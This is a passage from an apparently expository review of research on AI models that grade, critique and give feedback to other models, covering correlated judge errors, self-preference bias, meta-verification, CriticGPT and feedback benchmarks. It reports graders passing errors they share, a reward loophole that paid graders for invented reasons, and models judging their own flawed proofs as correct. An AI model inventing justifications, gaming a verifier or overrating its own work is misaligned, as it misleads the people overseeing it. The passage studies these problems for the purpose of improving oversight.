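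The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with an average of 67.5% for its members and 71.8% for the best one. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli used the test labels to identify the best member, which was not the same model on every dataset. A developer without labels would not know which member to choose, and a panel at least protects against a bad choice. The test also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

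More accurate graders can make more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
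| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open models and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than the three Gemini models. The effective number measures how different the models' errors are, not how many they make. Adding the small open models to the six frontier models doubled it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was still less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three models from different companies.

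Some of the correlation between frontier models may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every grader that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three graders each made independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, each grader would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for their main panel of open models. This suggests that wrong labels matter little for graders that make many real mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about graders that make few.

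Shared errors also affect comparisons between solvers. If ten graders each compare two systems' answers to 100 questions, the resulting 1,000 votes are not independent. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, treating the votes as independent made a difference look statistically significant when a test based on 100 questions did not.

More sophisticated ways of combining graders' votes have not solved the problem. Kohli tried both weighting graders by accuracy and using an established method that estimates each grader's error rates. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if its graders' errors were independent.

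### Why different models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so raw agreement does not show that they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. For example, if two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and their answers are independent with errors spread evenly, both will be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.5. Where possible, the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

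Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether graders favour similar models. Nine graders marked 39 models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A grader without the correct answer tends to pass mistakes that it would make itself, so the higher marks may not reflect favouritism.

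The researchers then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes became. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The result comes from multiple-choice tests and does not establish a cause, but it is a problem for panels because the errors that better models still make, though fewer, are harder for another good model to catch.

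Kim, Garg and colleagues independently found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. That baseline is somewhat too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On a larger leaderboard, sharing a developer or a base architecture each raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points. Accuracy was still associated with agreement on errors after the researchers accounted for such links, so using graders from different companies makes their errors only somewhat more independent.

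Confidence does not reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and the models tended to be confident when they gave the same wrong answer. The sample is too small to show that this happened more often than chance would predict.

### Do graders favour their own family's work?

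A grader might also overrate its own answers or those of related models. High marks alone do not prove this, because the answers may deserve them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the models that gave themselves high marks, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, also received high marks from other graders. The ten graders showed no significant self-preference on average once the analysis allowed for differences between them.

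Several studies find that graders favour models from their own family even after adjusting for quality. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, compared GPT-5.1's marks with those other graders gave the same conversations. GPT-5.1 favoured OpenAI's models over unrelated ones by 0.17 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese, even with its own conversations excluded. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a grader otherwise equally likely to choose either of two answers would prefer the one from a related model about 57% of the time. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, graders were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

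QEDBench, by contrast, found little evidence that graders favor solvers from their own model family. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated how much a grader's score changed when the solver belonged to the same family, after controlling for the experts' score, the grader's general strictness and the difficulty of the proof. On the 0-to-1 scale, the effect was −0.014 for DeepSeek, −0.009 for GPT, −0.002 for Claude and +0.033 for Gemini. They call these effects negligible, which is fair for three of the families, but Gemini's is about as large as the 0.035 by which GPT-5.2 Pro's average score exceeded the experts'.

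These findings can all be right because the studies measure different things. Graders in QEDBench judge whether a proof is correct using a detailed marking scheme, which leaves less room for taste than grading a conversation about feelings. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which graders favoured their own answers when judging style but not facts. QEDBench also measures quality with expert scores, whereas CompanionBench relies on other models' scores and *Who Judges Matters* relies partly on the panel's own votes. If those models score an answer too low, a grader that scores it correctly will seem biased.

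Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no overall self-preference on HealthBench because some graders favoured their own answers and others were harder on them. Another experiment cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* paired answers of equal quality, and eight of 20 graders favoured their own while nine favoured the other model's.

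Graders' errors can be correlated even when graders show almost no preference for solvers from their own model family. QEDBench estimates that preference by comparing how a grader treats related and unrelated solvers. If every grader overlooks the same gap in every solver's proofs, the estimate is zero, and a grader from another company will overlook the gap too.

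## Are the errors that a critique names real?

All the tests of graders and panels so far compare their verdicts with correct ones. As the cosine example showed, such comparisons cannot detect a grader that gives the right score for an invented reason.

A short proof that the product of three consecutive whole numbers, n, n + 1 and n + 2, is always divisible by 6 might have three steps. Step 1 is that at least one of the numbers is even, so the product is divisible by 2. Step 2 is that the numbers add up to 3n + 3, a multiple of 3, so their product must also be a multiple of 3. Step 3 combines the two results. The statement is true, but Step 2 is invalid. For example, 1, 4 and 7 add up to 12, a multiple of 3, but their product is 28, which is not.

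An expert gives the proof 0 out of 1, and so do two graders. The first grader objects that a sum can be a multiple of 3 when the product is not. The second wrongly claims that the three numbers add up to 3n + 2. If the two graders always gave the same scores, their error rates, kappa and correlation with the experts would be identical, even if the second invented all its reasons. Only meta-verification, which checks the critiques themselves, would reveal the difference.

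In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reason. Experts with doctoral-level training analysed 888 university-level proofs written by AI models. Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared each explanation with the experts' analysis. Its ratings agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table shows results for four of the eleven models.

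| Grader | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

On average, the eleven models rejected about 57% of flawed proofs, but only about 45% for a reason that matched the experts', a drop of 12.3 points. So about a fifth of the correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. Fewer probably named an entirely invented error, since an explanation that found only part of the problem could also fail to match. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few flawed proofs, but its reason matched in more than nine out of ten of those cases. GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many, and about a quarter of its reasons did not match.

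### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a grader to give true reasons for its scores. The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes a critique that ends in a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale.

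In the first version, the training reward was the product of two parts. The format reward, R_format, is 1 if the reply contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The score reward depends on the distance between the grader's score s′ and the expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

An exact match earns 1, a score that is one level off earns 0.5, and a 0 where the expert gave 1 earns nothing.

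Neither part of the reward depends on whether the named errors exist, so the second grader in the example above would earn the full reward even though its claim about the sum is false. Training would therefore reinforce invented reasons as strongly as true ones.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the critiques themselves. A critique gets 0 if every error it names is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the errors are real but the critique contains misstatements or its score doesn't fit them. Otherwise it gets 1. The researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which rates critiques in the same way. They then added its rating to the grader's reward:

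R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The first grader's critique now earns 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the second's earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the three parts were averaged instead of multiplied, the second grader would still get two thirds of the reward even though it made up its reason.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's mean rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. Score accuracy alone would not have shown this change. But the new grader had been trained to get high ratings from the same meta-verifier. If the meta-verifier tends to accept a certain kind of false objection, the grader could learn to make that objection and the mean would still rise. Expert ratings of the same critiques would be a better test.

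The ratings also don't account for errors that a critique misses. Under the meta-verification rules, a critique that names no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong. The score reward partly makes up for this by penalising a grader that passes a flawed proof. But once a grader has named one real, fatal error, naming a second cannot raise its reward, and would halve it if the second were unfounded. So the reward favours short, safe critiques, which are enough to support a verdict but may not tell an author everything that needs fixing.

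Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's critiques of its own proofs. When they asked the model to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They gave the proof's score 76% of the weight in the reward and the self-critique 24%. The self-critique earns R_score × R_meta, so a model that submits a proof that scores 0 gets a reward of 0.24 for accurately describing its flaws and nothing for calling it correct.

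Experts later checked the model's best proofs for 24 competition problems. The model had fully solved 20, and those proofs had passed all 64 of its own checks. On the other four, it had typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This is better evidence than the 0.96 because people judged the proofs, but there were only four unsolved problems.

Rewarding a grader for its reasons may also improve its verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one grader on verdicts alone and another on how well its critique matched the experts' analysis. The grader trained on critiques rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about as many sound ones. The test contained only 94 proofs, so the gap is fewer than five proofs. If the gain is real, it may have appeared here and not at DeepSeek because Kong and colleagues' checker could compare each reason with an expert's,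 while DeepSeek's meta-verifier had only the problem, the proof and the critique.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As a solver improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to label each proof. Shao and colleagues used the grader and meta-verifier to label new proofs automatically:

1. The grader writes n independent critiques of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports an error m times. A majority of these checks must support the critique for it to count as confirmed.
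3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no critique is confirmed, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and five critiques find nothing wrong, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. If the checks confirm both zeros, the label is 0. If they reject all three objections, the label is 1. If they confirm only one zero, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

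The procedure relies on it being easier to check a named error than to find one. A grader looking for a flaw in the divisibility proof has to test every step, and there may be no flaw to find. A meta-verifier checking the objection about 3n + 2 only has to add three numbers. The advantage should be greater for a long proof, where the grader must search many pages and the meta-verifier may need only one passage. It shrinks when the objection is that a lemma needs a proof, because judging an omission can be as hard as the original search.

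In a hypothetical example, a grader notices a certain flaw in 20% of its attempts and invents a flaw in a sound proof in 10%. With 16 independent attempts, it would find the real flaw at least once 97% of the time, but it would also raise at least one false objection to 81% of sound proofs. If the checks keep 90% of the real objections and discard 95% of the invented ones, the grader would still find the real flaw 96% of the time and would raise false objections to only 8% of sound proofs. Repeated searching is practical only because the checks remove false objections with little effort.

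In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced expert labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a rate. The procedure fails when all n critiques overlook the same flaw, which often happens when they come from one model. The proof then gets a 1 and enters the training data as sound, which teaches the next grader to overlook that flaw too.

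### Finding more errors or raising fewer false alarms

Precision is the share of the errors a critic names that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that it names. A critic that lists twenty suspected errors will usually have better recall and worse precision than one that lists only its two strongest.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) examined this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that they knew what the errors were and where to find them. Contractors then rated critiques on whether they caught the bug, whether they missed anything serious, and whether they contained invented bugs or nitpicks (complaints too minor to raise). The contractors preferred the model's critiques to human-written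 ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and selected the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for every passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. They did not know which bonus size would be best for collecting training data, since finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

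Even with these methods, CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they were mostly doing meta-verification by hand.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

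#### A reviewer that programmers will keep reading

OpenAI later put a code reviewer into everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. The developers deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want comments that maximise

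P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than about a 27% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 10 minutes to fix, the chance has to exceed 80%. Even correct comments about style can take longer to check than the time they save.

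Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its comments on those pull requests lead to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code.

None of these figures measures the reviewer's precision, because an author may accept a harmless but pointless suggestion, especially since Codex often helps make the change, or may ignore a correct warning about a rare case. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is worse at judging code from its own underlying model, or that people treat comments on that code differently. The figures also leave out bugs the reviewer missed.

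OpenAI measured recall only on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The test leaves out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, so recall on all bugs could be a good deal lower. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the test also cannot show whether new findings are correct until a person checks them.

GPT-5 caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. The researchers also argue that the right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms depends on who receives the comments. A checker used only in training can be over-sensitive, because catching errors matters more there and no programmer has to read its comments.

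A false alarm can be based on something that is really in the work. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict. It often treated a routine omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. A checker that verified only whether the omission existed, and not whether it justified the score, would have confirmed many of these objections.

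### Locating the first wrong step

A developer can test a critic without reading its prose if experts have marked where a solution first goes wrong. ProcessBench, which made this test popular in 2024, has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Its main score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so the score is low if the critic either misses errors or objects to sound work. GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025).

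Rahman and colleagues also found that a correct final answer can mislead a grader that is labelling individual steps. The grader tended to approve flawed steps when the solution reached the right answer and to reject sound steps when it didn't. Checking each step 16 times without the answer and taking the majority vote gave slightly better training data. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled without seeing the model's labels, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, while single checks matched 76% of the time.

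*FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes binary accuracy, which requires telling sound proofs from flawed ones, from exact accuracy, which also requires naming the first wrong step. On *Hard2Verify*, which has 200 solutions by strong models to recent competition problems, GPT-5's accuracy was 89.7% for whole solutions and 70.6% for the first wrong step, averaged over sound and flawed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.7% to 52.5%. The two tests used different instructions, so these gaps don't come purely from errors in locating the wrong step.

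Good results on older tests don't carry over to the solutions in *Hard2Verify*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, got 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Weaker graders approved nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B's results, for example, imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

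A critique can identify the incorrect step and still give a made-up reason. In the divisibility example, the grader that invented the sum 3n + 2 objected to Step 2, which is incorrect, so a test that checks only the error's location would give it full marks.

The first error may also be unimportant. If Step 1 had stated that *exactly* one of the three numbers is even, it would be false whenever n is even, because n + 2 is then even too. But replacing "exactly" with "at least" would repair it. On a first-error test, a critic would pass by naming Step 1 and fail by naming Step 2, whose error breaks the proof. Kong and colleagues therefore asked their experts to read each proof to the end and to separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

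#### Errors in research papers

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built two tests from research mathematics. The first contains 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, missed roughly 40% of these errors even when the researchers combined eight runs, and it reported several others per paper that matched no known error.

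Some of those extra reports could be right, since authors disclose only the errors they know about. If a critic names ten errors in a paper and two match the disclosed ones, its measured precision is 20%, but its true precision is 70% if five of the other eight are also real. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat the measured precision as a lower bound.

In their second test, an objection must identify both where a proof goes wrong and why. Two or three mathematicians refereed each of the test's 16 AI-written proofs, which contain 24 errors in total. A single run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one of them. The researchers then had the model rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check the modules separately. This raised the share of errors found to 66%, while the share of objections that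 matched an error was almost unchanged at 77%.

The method seems promising because it finds more errors without raising more false alarms, but the gain is small, about 16 errors instead of 13. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees', so it was judging its own critiques. Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete. That assumption is more plausible for the referees' list than for the authors' corrections, though referees overlook errors too.

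### Overlap with a reference critique

Many answers, such as essays or advice, have no first wrong step and may be weak in several ways at once. Researchers therefore compare a critique of such an answer with one written by a person. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for graders that read two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. A grader that guesses is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of a sound critique.

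Their method teaches a model to predict, from human critiques, the main points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on how the grader's critique treats it. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets two of four points right, omits one and misstates one scores 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. During training, a grader that chose the right answer received a bonus proportional to this score.

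Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the finished graders' critiques with human ones. They counted a critique as unreliable if its overlap with the human critique's core arguments was 0.5 or less. By this standard, 17% of the larger grader's correct choices and 28% of the smaller one's came with unreliable critiques. Without the bonus, the figures were 26% and 34%. Rewarding the reasons helped here too, but a substantial share of correct choices still came with reasons that a person had not given.

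Such reasons need not be wrong. Two people can prefer the same essay for different but equally good reasons, and a reference critique lists only what one of them noticed. Overlap scores handle claims outside that list badly. Keypoint-F1 ignores them, so a critique that covers all four reference points and adds six invented faults still scores a perfect 1. Another measure that Li and colleagues use penalizes every additional claim. It divides twice the number of matched claims by the total number of claims in both critiques, so the same critique would score 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. It would get the same score if all six additional faults were real and the human reviewer had missed them.

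This problem is likely to matter more as critics improve. Huang and colleagues reviewed officially sound proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found critical errors in half of them. An overlap score would have counted all of GPT-5-mini's objections to these proofs as false. People had to read each objection and check it against the proof to tell which ones were right.

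## Does a correct critique help the weaker model?

A critique can identify a real error, give the right reason for it and still leave the solver with a wrong answer. Researchers test whether critiques help by giving them to a solver and checking its next attempt. Solvers usually improve, but much of the improvement would have come from trying again without a critique, and some mistakes remain even when the critic has the right answer.

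### Judging a critique by the revision

*RealCritic*, from January 2025, is an early example of this approach. It first examines the older method, which counts a critique as good if its verdict on the solution is right. Human reviewers judged about a third of the critiques with right verdicts to be of low quality. In RealCritic, the critic instead reads a solution, critiques it and writes a corrected one, and only the corrected answer is scored. About half of the 2,093 solutions are already right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. On average across eight tests of mathematics and science, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6% and GPT-4o scored 55.1%.

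These scores are about 16 and 5 points above 50%, but that is a poor baseline because a critic can ignore the solution and solve the problem itself. The researchers worded their instructions to discourage this and checked the replies for it. Yet when GPT-4o answered the same questions directly, it got 58.6% right, more than it did as a critic. The same was true of four of the six models. One reason is that the critics turned some right answers into wrong ones, which lowered their scores by 15 to 30 points on two science tests, GPQA and MMLU-STEM.

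The design also leaves out the weaker model, because the critic makes the corrections itself. Later studies therefore give the critique to a separate solver.

### Other reasons for a better answer

A solver can improve after a critique for at least three reasons that have nothing to do with understanding it.

A weaker model can improve after a critique partly because it gets an extra attempt, so experiments need a retry baseline with the same number of attempts but no critique. Even this baseline overstates what retrying achieves in practice, because software that has the correct answer stops the solver as soon as it succeeds. Outside a test, somebody would have to choose among the attempts.

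Another is answer leakage, where the critic gives away the answer and the solver copies it. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, a Google DeepMind study, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) let the critic see the solution but told it not to reveal it. They searched the critiques for the answer and also had a model check them. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) found leaks in at most 5% of critiques, and fewer when the critic had not seen the answer. At a rate of 5%, if leaks were independent, 37% of conversations with nine critiques would contain at least one.

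Leakage is also a matter of degree. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' examples, the solver had to work out how four copies of a coloured shape were rotated in a grid puzzle. The critic gave the correct rotation of each copy and left the solver to draw the grid. The critique did not contain the final answer, but it revealed the rule, and finding the rule is most of the difficulty in such a puzzle.

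The third reason is that a second attempt can raise the score by fixing an answer's format, without any better reasoning. This happens when the checking software cannot read a correct first answer, perhaps because the solver left out a required label. It may have happened in *RealCritic*, where o1-mini was the only model that improved on average by criticising its own answers. Its first attempts scored only 68.1% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, while the five other models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. On College Math it scored 20.1%, about half of what the others did. After self-critique it scored 87.5% and 44.1%, much like the others. Without these two tests, its average gain of 3.3 points becomes a loss of 2.9.

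### Critics that know the answer

*Feedback Friction* tests how much solvers can improve under nearly ideal conditions. The solver answers a question, and software compares its answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. On each new try, it can see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

The nine tasks include competition mathematics, factual questions, graduate-level science and two kinds of multiplication. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, the setting in which it reasons at length. The researchers compared three levels of feedback:

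- a bare statement that the answer is wrong
- a critique by the solver itself, written with the correct answer in view
- a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, also written with the correct answer in view

The critic also received a worked solution where one existed. The researchers told the critic not to reveal the answer, and software replaced any statement of the final answer with the word "masked". In most tasks the intermediate steps stayed visible.

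Better feedback helped considerably. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, which was 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the critiques raised its score by 10.6 points to 96.5%. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so retrying alone cannot explain the differences.

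Another result suggests that the critiques help beyond giving the model more attempts. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer each TriviaQA question 100 times, and on 122 of the questions it was right at most about 10% of the time. With feedback, it solved 75% of these within ten rounds. Ten independent attempts would have solved only about 65% even if each had a 10% chance of being right, and the model's first attempts were right only 4% of the time. Some of the gain could still come from leakage, because a critic that knows the answer to a trivia question can describe it without naming it.

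#### How far the solvers fell short

All the solvers improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compare their final scores with a target accuracy, which is what an ideal solver would achieve by making full use of the feedback. They define the target in words and refer to their classification of the remaining failures for the calculation. This suggests the following formula:

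target accuracy = final accuracy + share of all questions left unsolved because of the solver

If a solver ends at 80% and 14 of the 20 missing points are classified as solver errors, the target is 94%. The other 6 points are lost to poor feedback or faulty questions, which even an ideal solver could not overcome.

The best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. These gaps amount to few questions, about five to seven of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and about six to sixteen of the 198 questions on GPQA.

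The gap on GPQA is nevertheless surprising, because the questions have only four options. A solver that ruled out each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, without knowing any science. Even random guessing would solve 92% of the initially missed questions in nine further tries. But when Maverick was told only that its answers were wrong, it still had about 14% of the questions wrong after ten rounds. The researchers noticed that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options. This is clear evidence that the solvers failed to use correct feedback, because being told that a choice is wrong is enough to rule it out.

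Forcing the solvers to try something new helped. Raising the temperature from round to round did little by itself. The researchers then had the solver write 25 answers each round and discarded any it had already tried. Scores rose on every task they tested this way but stayed below the target.

#### Who was to blame for the remaining failures?

OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, classified the two Claude solvers' remaining failures on four tasks and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the solver. Two people labelled a sample of 50 failures per task. o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini.

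| Task | What the critic saw | Failures blamed on the solver | Failures blamed on the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | answer and solution | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | answer and solution | 86–100% | 0–14% |
| TriviaQA | answer only | 72% | 25–28% |
| MMLU Pro | answer only | 63–65% | 28–31% |

The ranges cover Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. Feedback was at fault much less often when the critic had a worked solution. When GPT-4.1 mini had only the answer, it sometimes had to invent the reasoning. In one question about an insurance contract, it had the correct option but repeatedly explained the law in a way that pointed the solver toward a different one.

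o4-mini's labels could agree with human labels even if the categories were poorly chosen. Its instructions counted feedback as wrong if it was mistaken, vague or missed the actual error, and attributed the failure to the solver if it didn't use the feedback properly. The second category includes both solvers that ignore good feedback and solvers that try to follow it but make a new mistake. The paper calls both "feedback resistance", a term that suggests unwillingness even when the solver was unable to apply the feedback.

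Even the paper's example of resistance is debatable, because the solver may have been right to ignore the critic. The solver, Llama 4 Scout, chose wheat when asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, replied at length that the solver should find the crop that really started it, but gave no evidence against wheat, and the solver chose wheat again. Wheat is wrong according to the answer key, but the Green Revolution, another name for the same event, is usually traced to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat.

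A better example is a geometry problem that asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it treated the region around the centre as a rectangle with sides half as long. The critique correctly explained that slanted lines bound the region, each halfway between the centre and a corner. Each line cuts the area of its quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2. Llama 4 Scout wrote that its understanding had changed, repeated the remark about the lines and answered 1/4 again.

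The researchers asked solvers whether they understood the feedback, and more than 95% of the replies were yes. More than 96% also expressed willingness to update their beliefs. A developer therefore can't tell by asking the solver whether a critique worked.

#### Does confidence make a solver resist?

The researchers tested several explanations for solvers' resistance to feedback. Solvers were no more resistant on familiar subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and their resistance did not consistently increase with longer calculations. Particular questions did not explain it either, since the three Llama models had only one failure in common among the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one of them failed.

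An early version of the paper also ruled out overconfidence. It measured confidence by the average probability that the solver gave to each piece of text in its answer, which did not reliably predict improvement. The version of *Feedback Friction* presented at NeurIPS 2025 reports that confidence does predict resistance when measured by semantic entropy, which depends on how much a solver's answers vary in meaning. The solver answers the same question 50 times, and the researchers group the answers by their final result:

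semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each group. The entropy is 0 if all 50 answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two results. Solvers with entropy near zero hardly improved with feedback, while those with high entropy solved 40% to 80% of the questions they had initially missed.

This does not show that confidence causes resistance to feedback. The solver gave the 50 answers after reading the feedback, so low entropy on a missed question may only mean that it was still repeating the wrong answer. A solver whose answers vary would also improve more by retrying without feedback, because it has more chances to reach the right answer. Showing that confident solvers use critiques less well would require subtracting the gain from retrying without feedback at each level of entropy.

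#### How strong was the "strong" critic?

The paper calls GPT-4.1 mini's critiques "strong-model" feedback, but GPT-4.1 mini is a small model that does not reason at length. When it advised Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, a weaker model that had the answer was probably correcting a stronger one. The researchers report that they chose GPT-4.1 mini because it was the cheapest, and Claude 3.7 and o4-mini gave feedback of similar quality in internal tests. However, o4-mini was much better than GPT-4.1 mini at working out why a solver had failed, which is similar to what a critic needs to do. The study therefore shows that solvers leave much of an informed critic's advice unused, but it does not show that they would do the same if the critic were much more capable than they are.

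Other solvers have this problem too. Klissarov and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on difficult mathematics, programming and puzzles, with critics that could see the solution or the results of hidden tests. All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds of feedback. GPT-5 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics test where the two models' first attempts were about equally accurate. Klissarov and colleagues also trained solvers to make better use of feedback.

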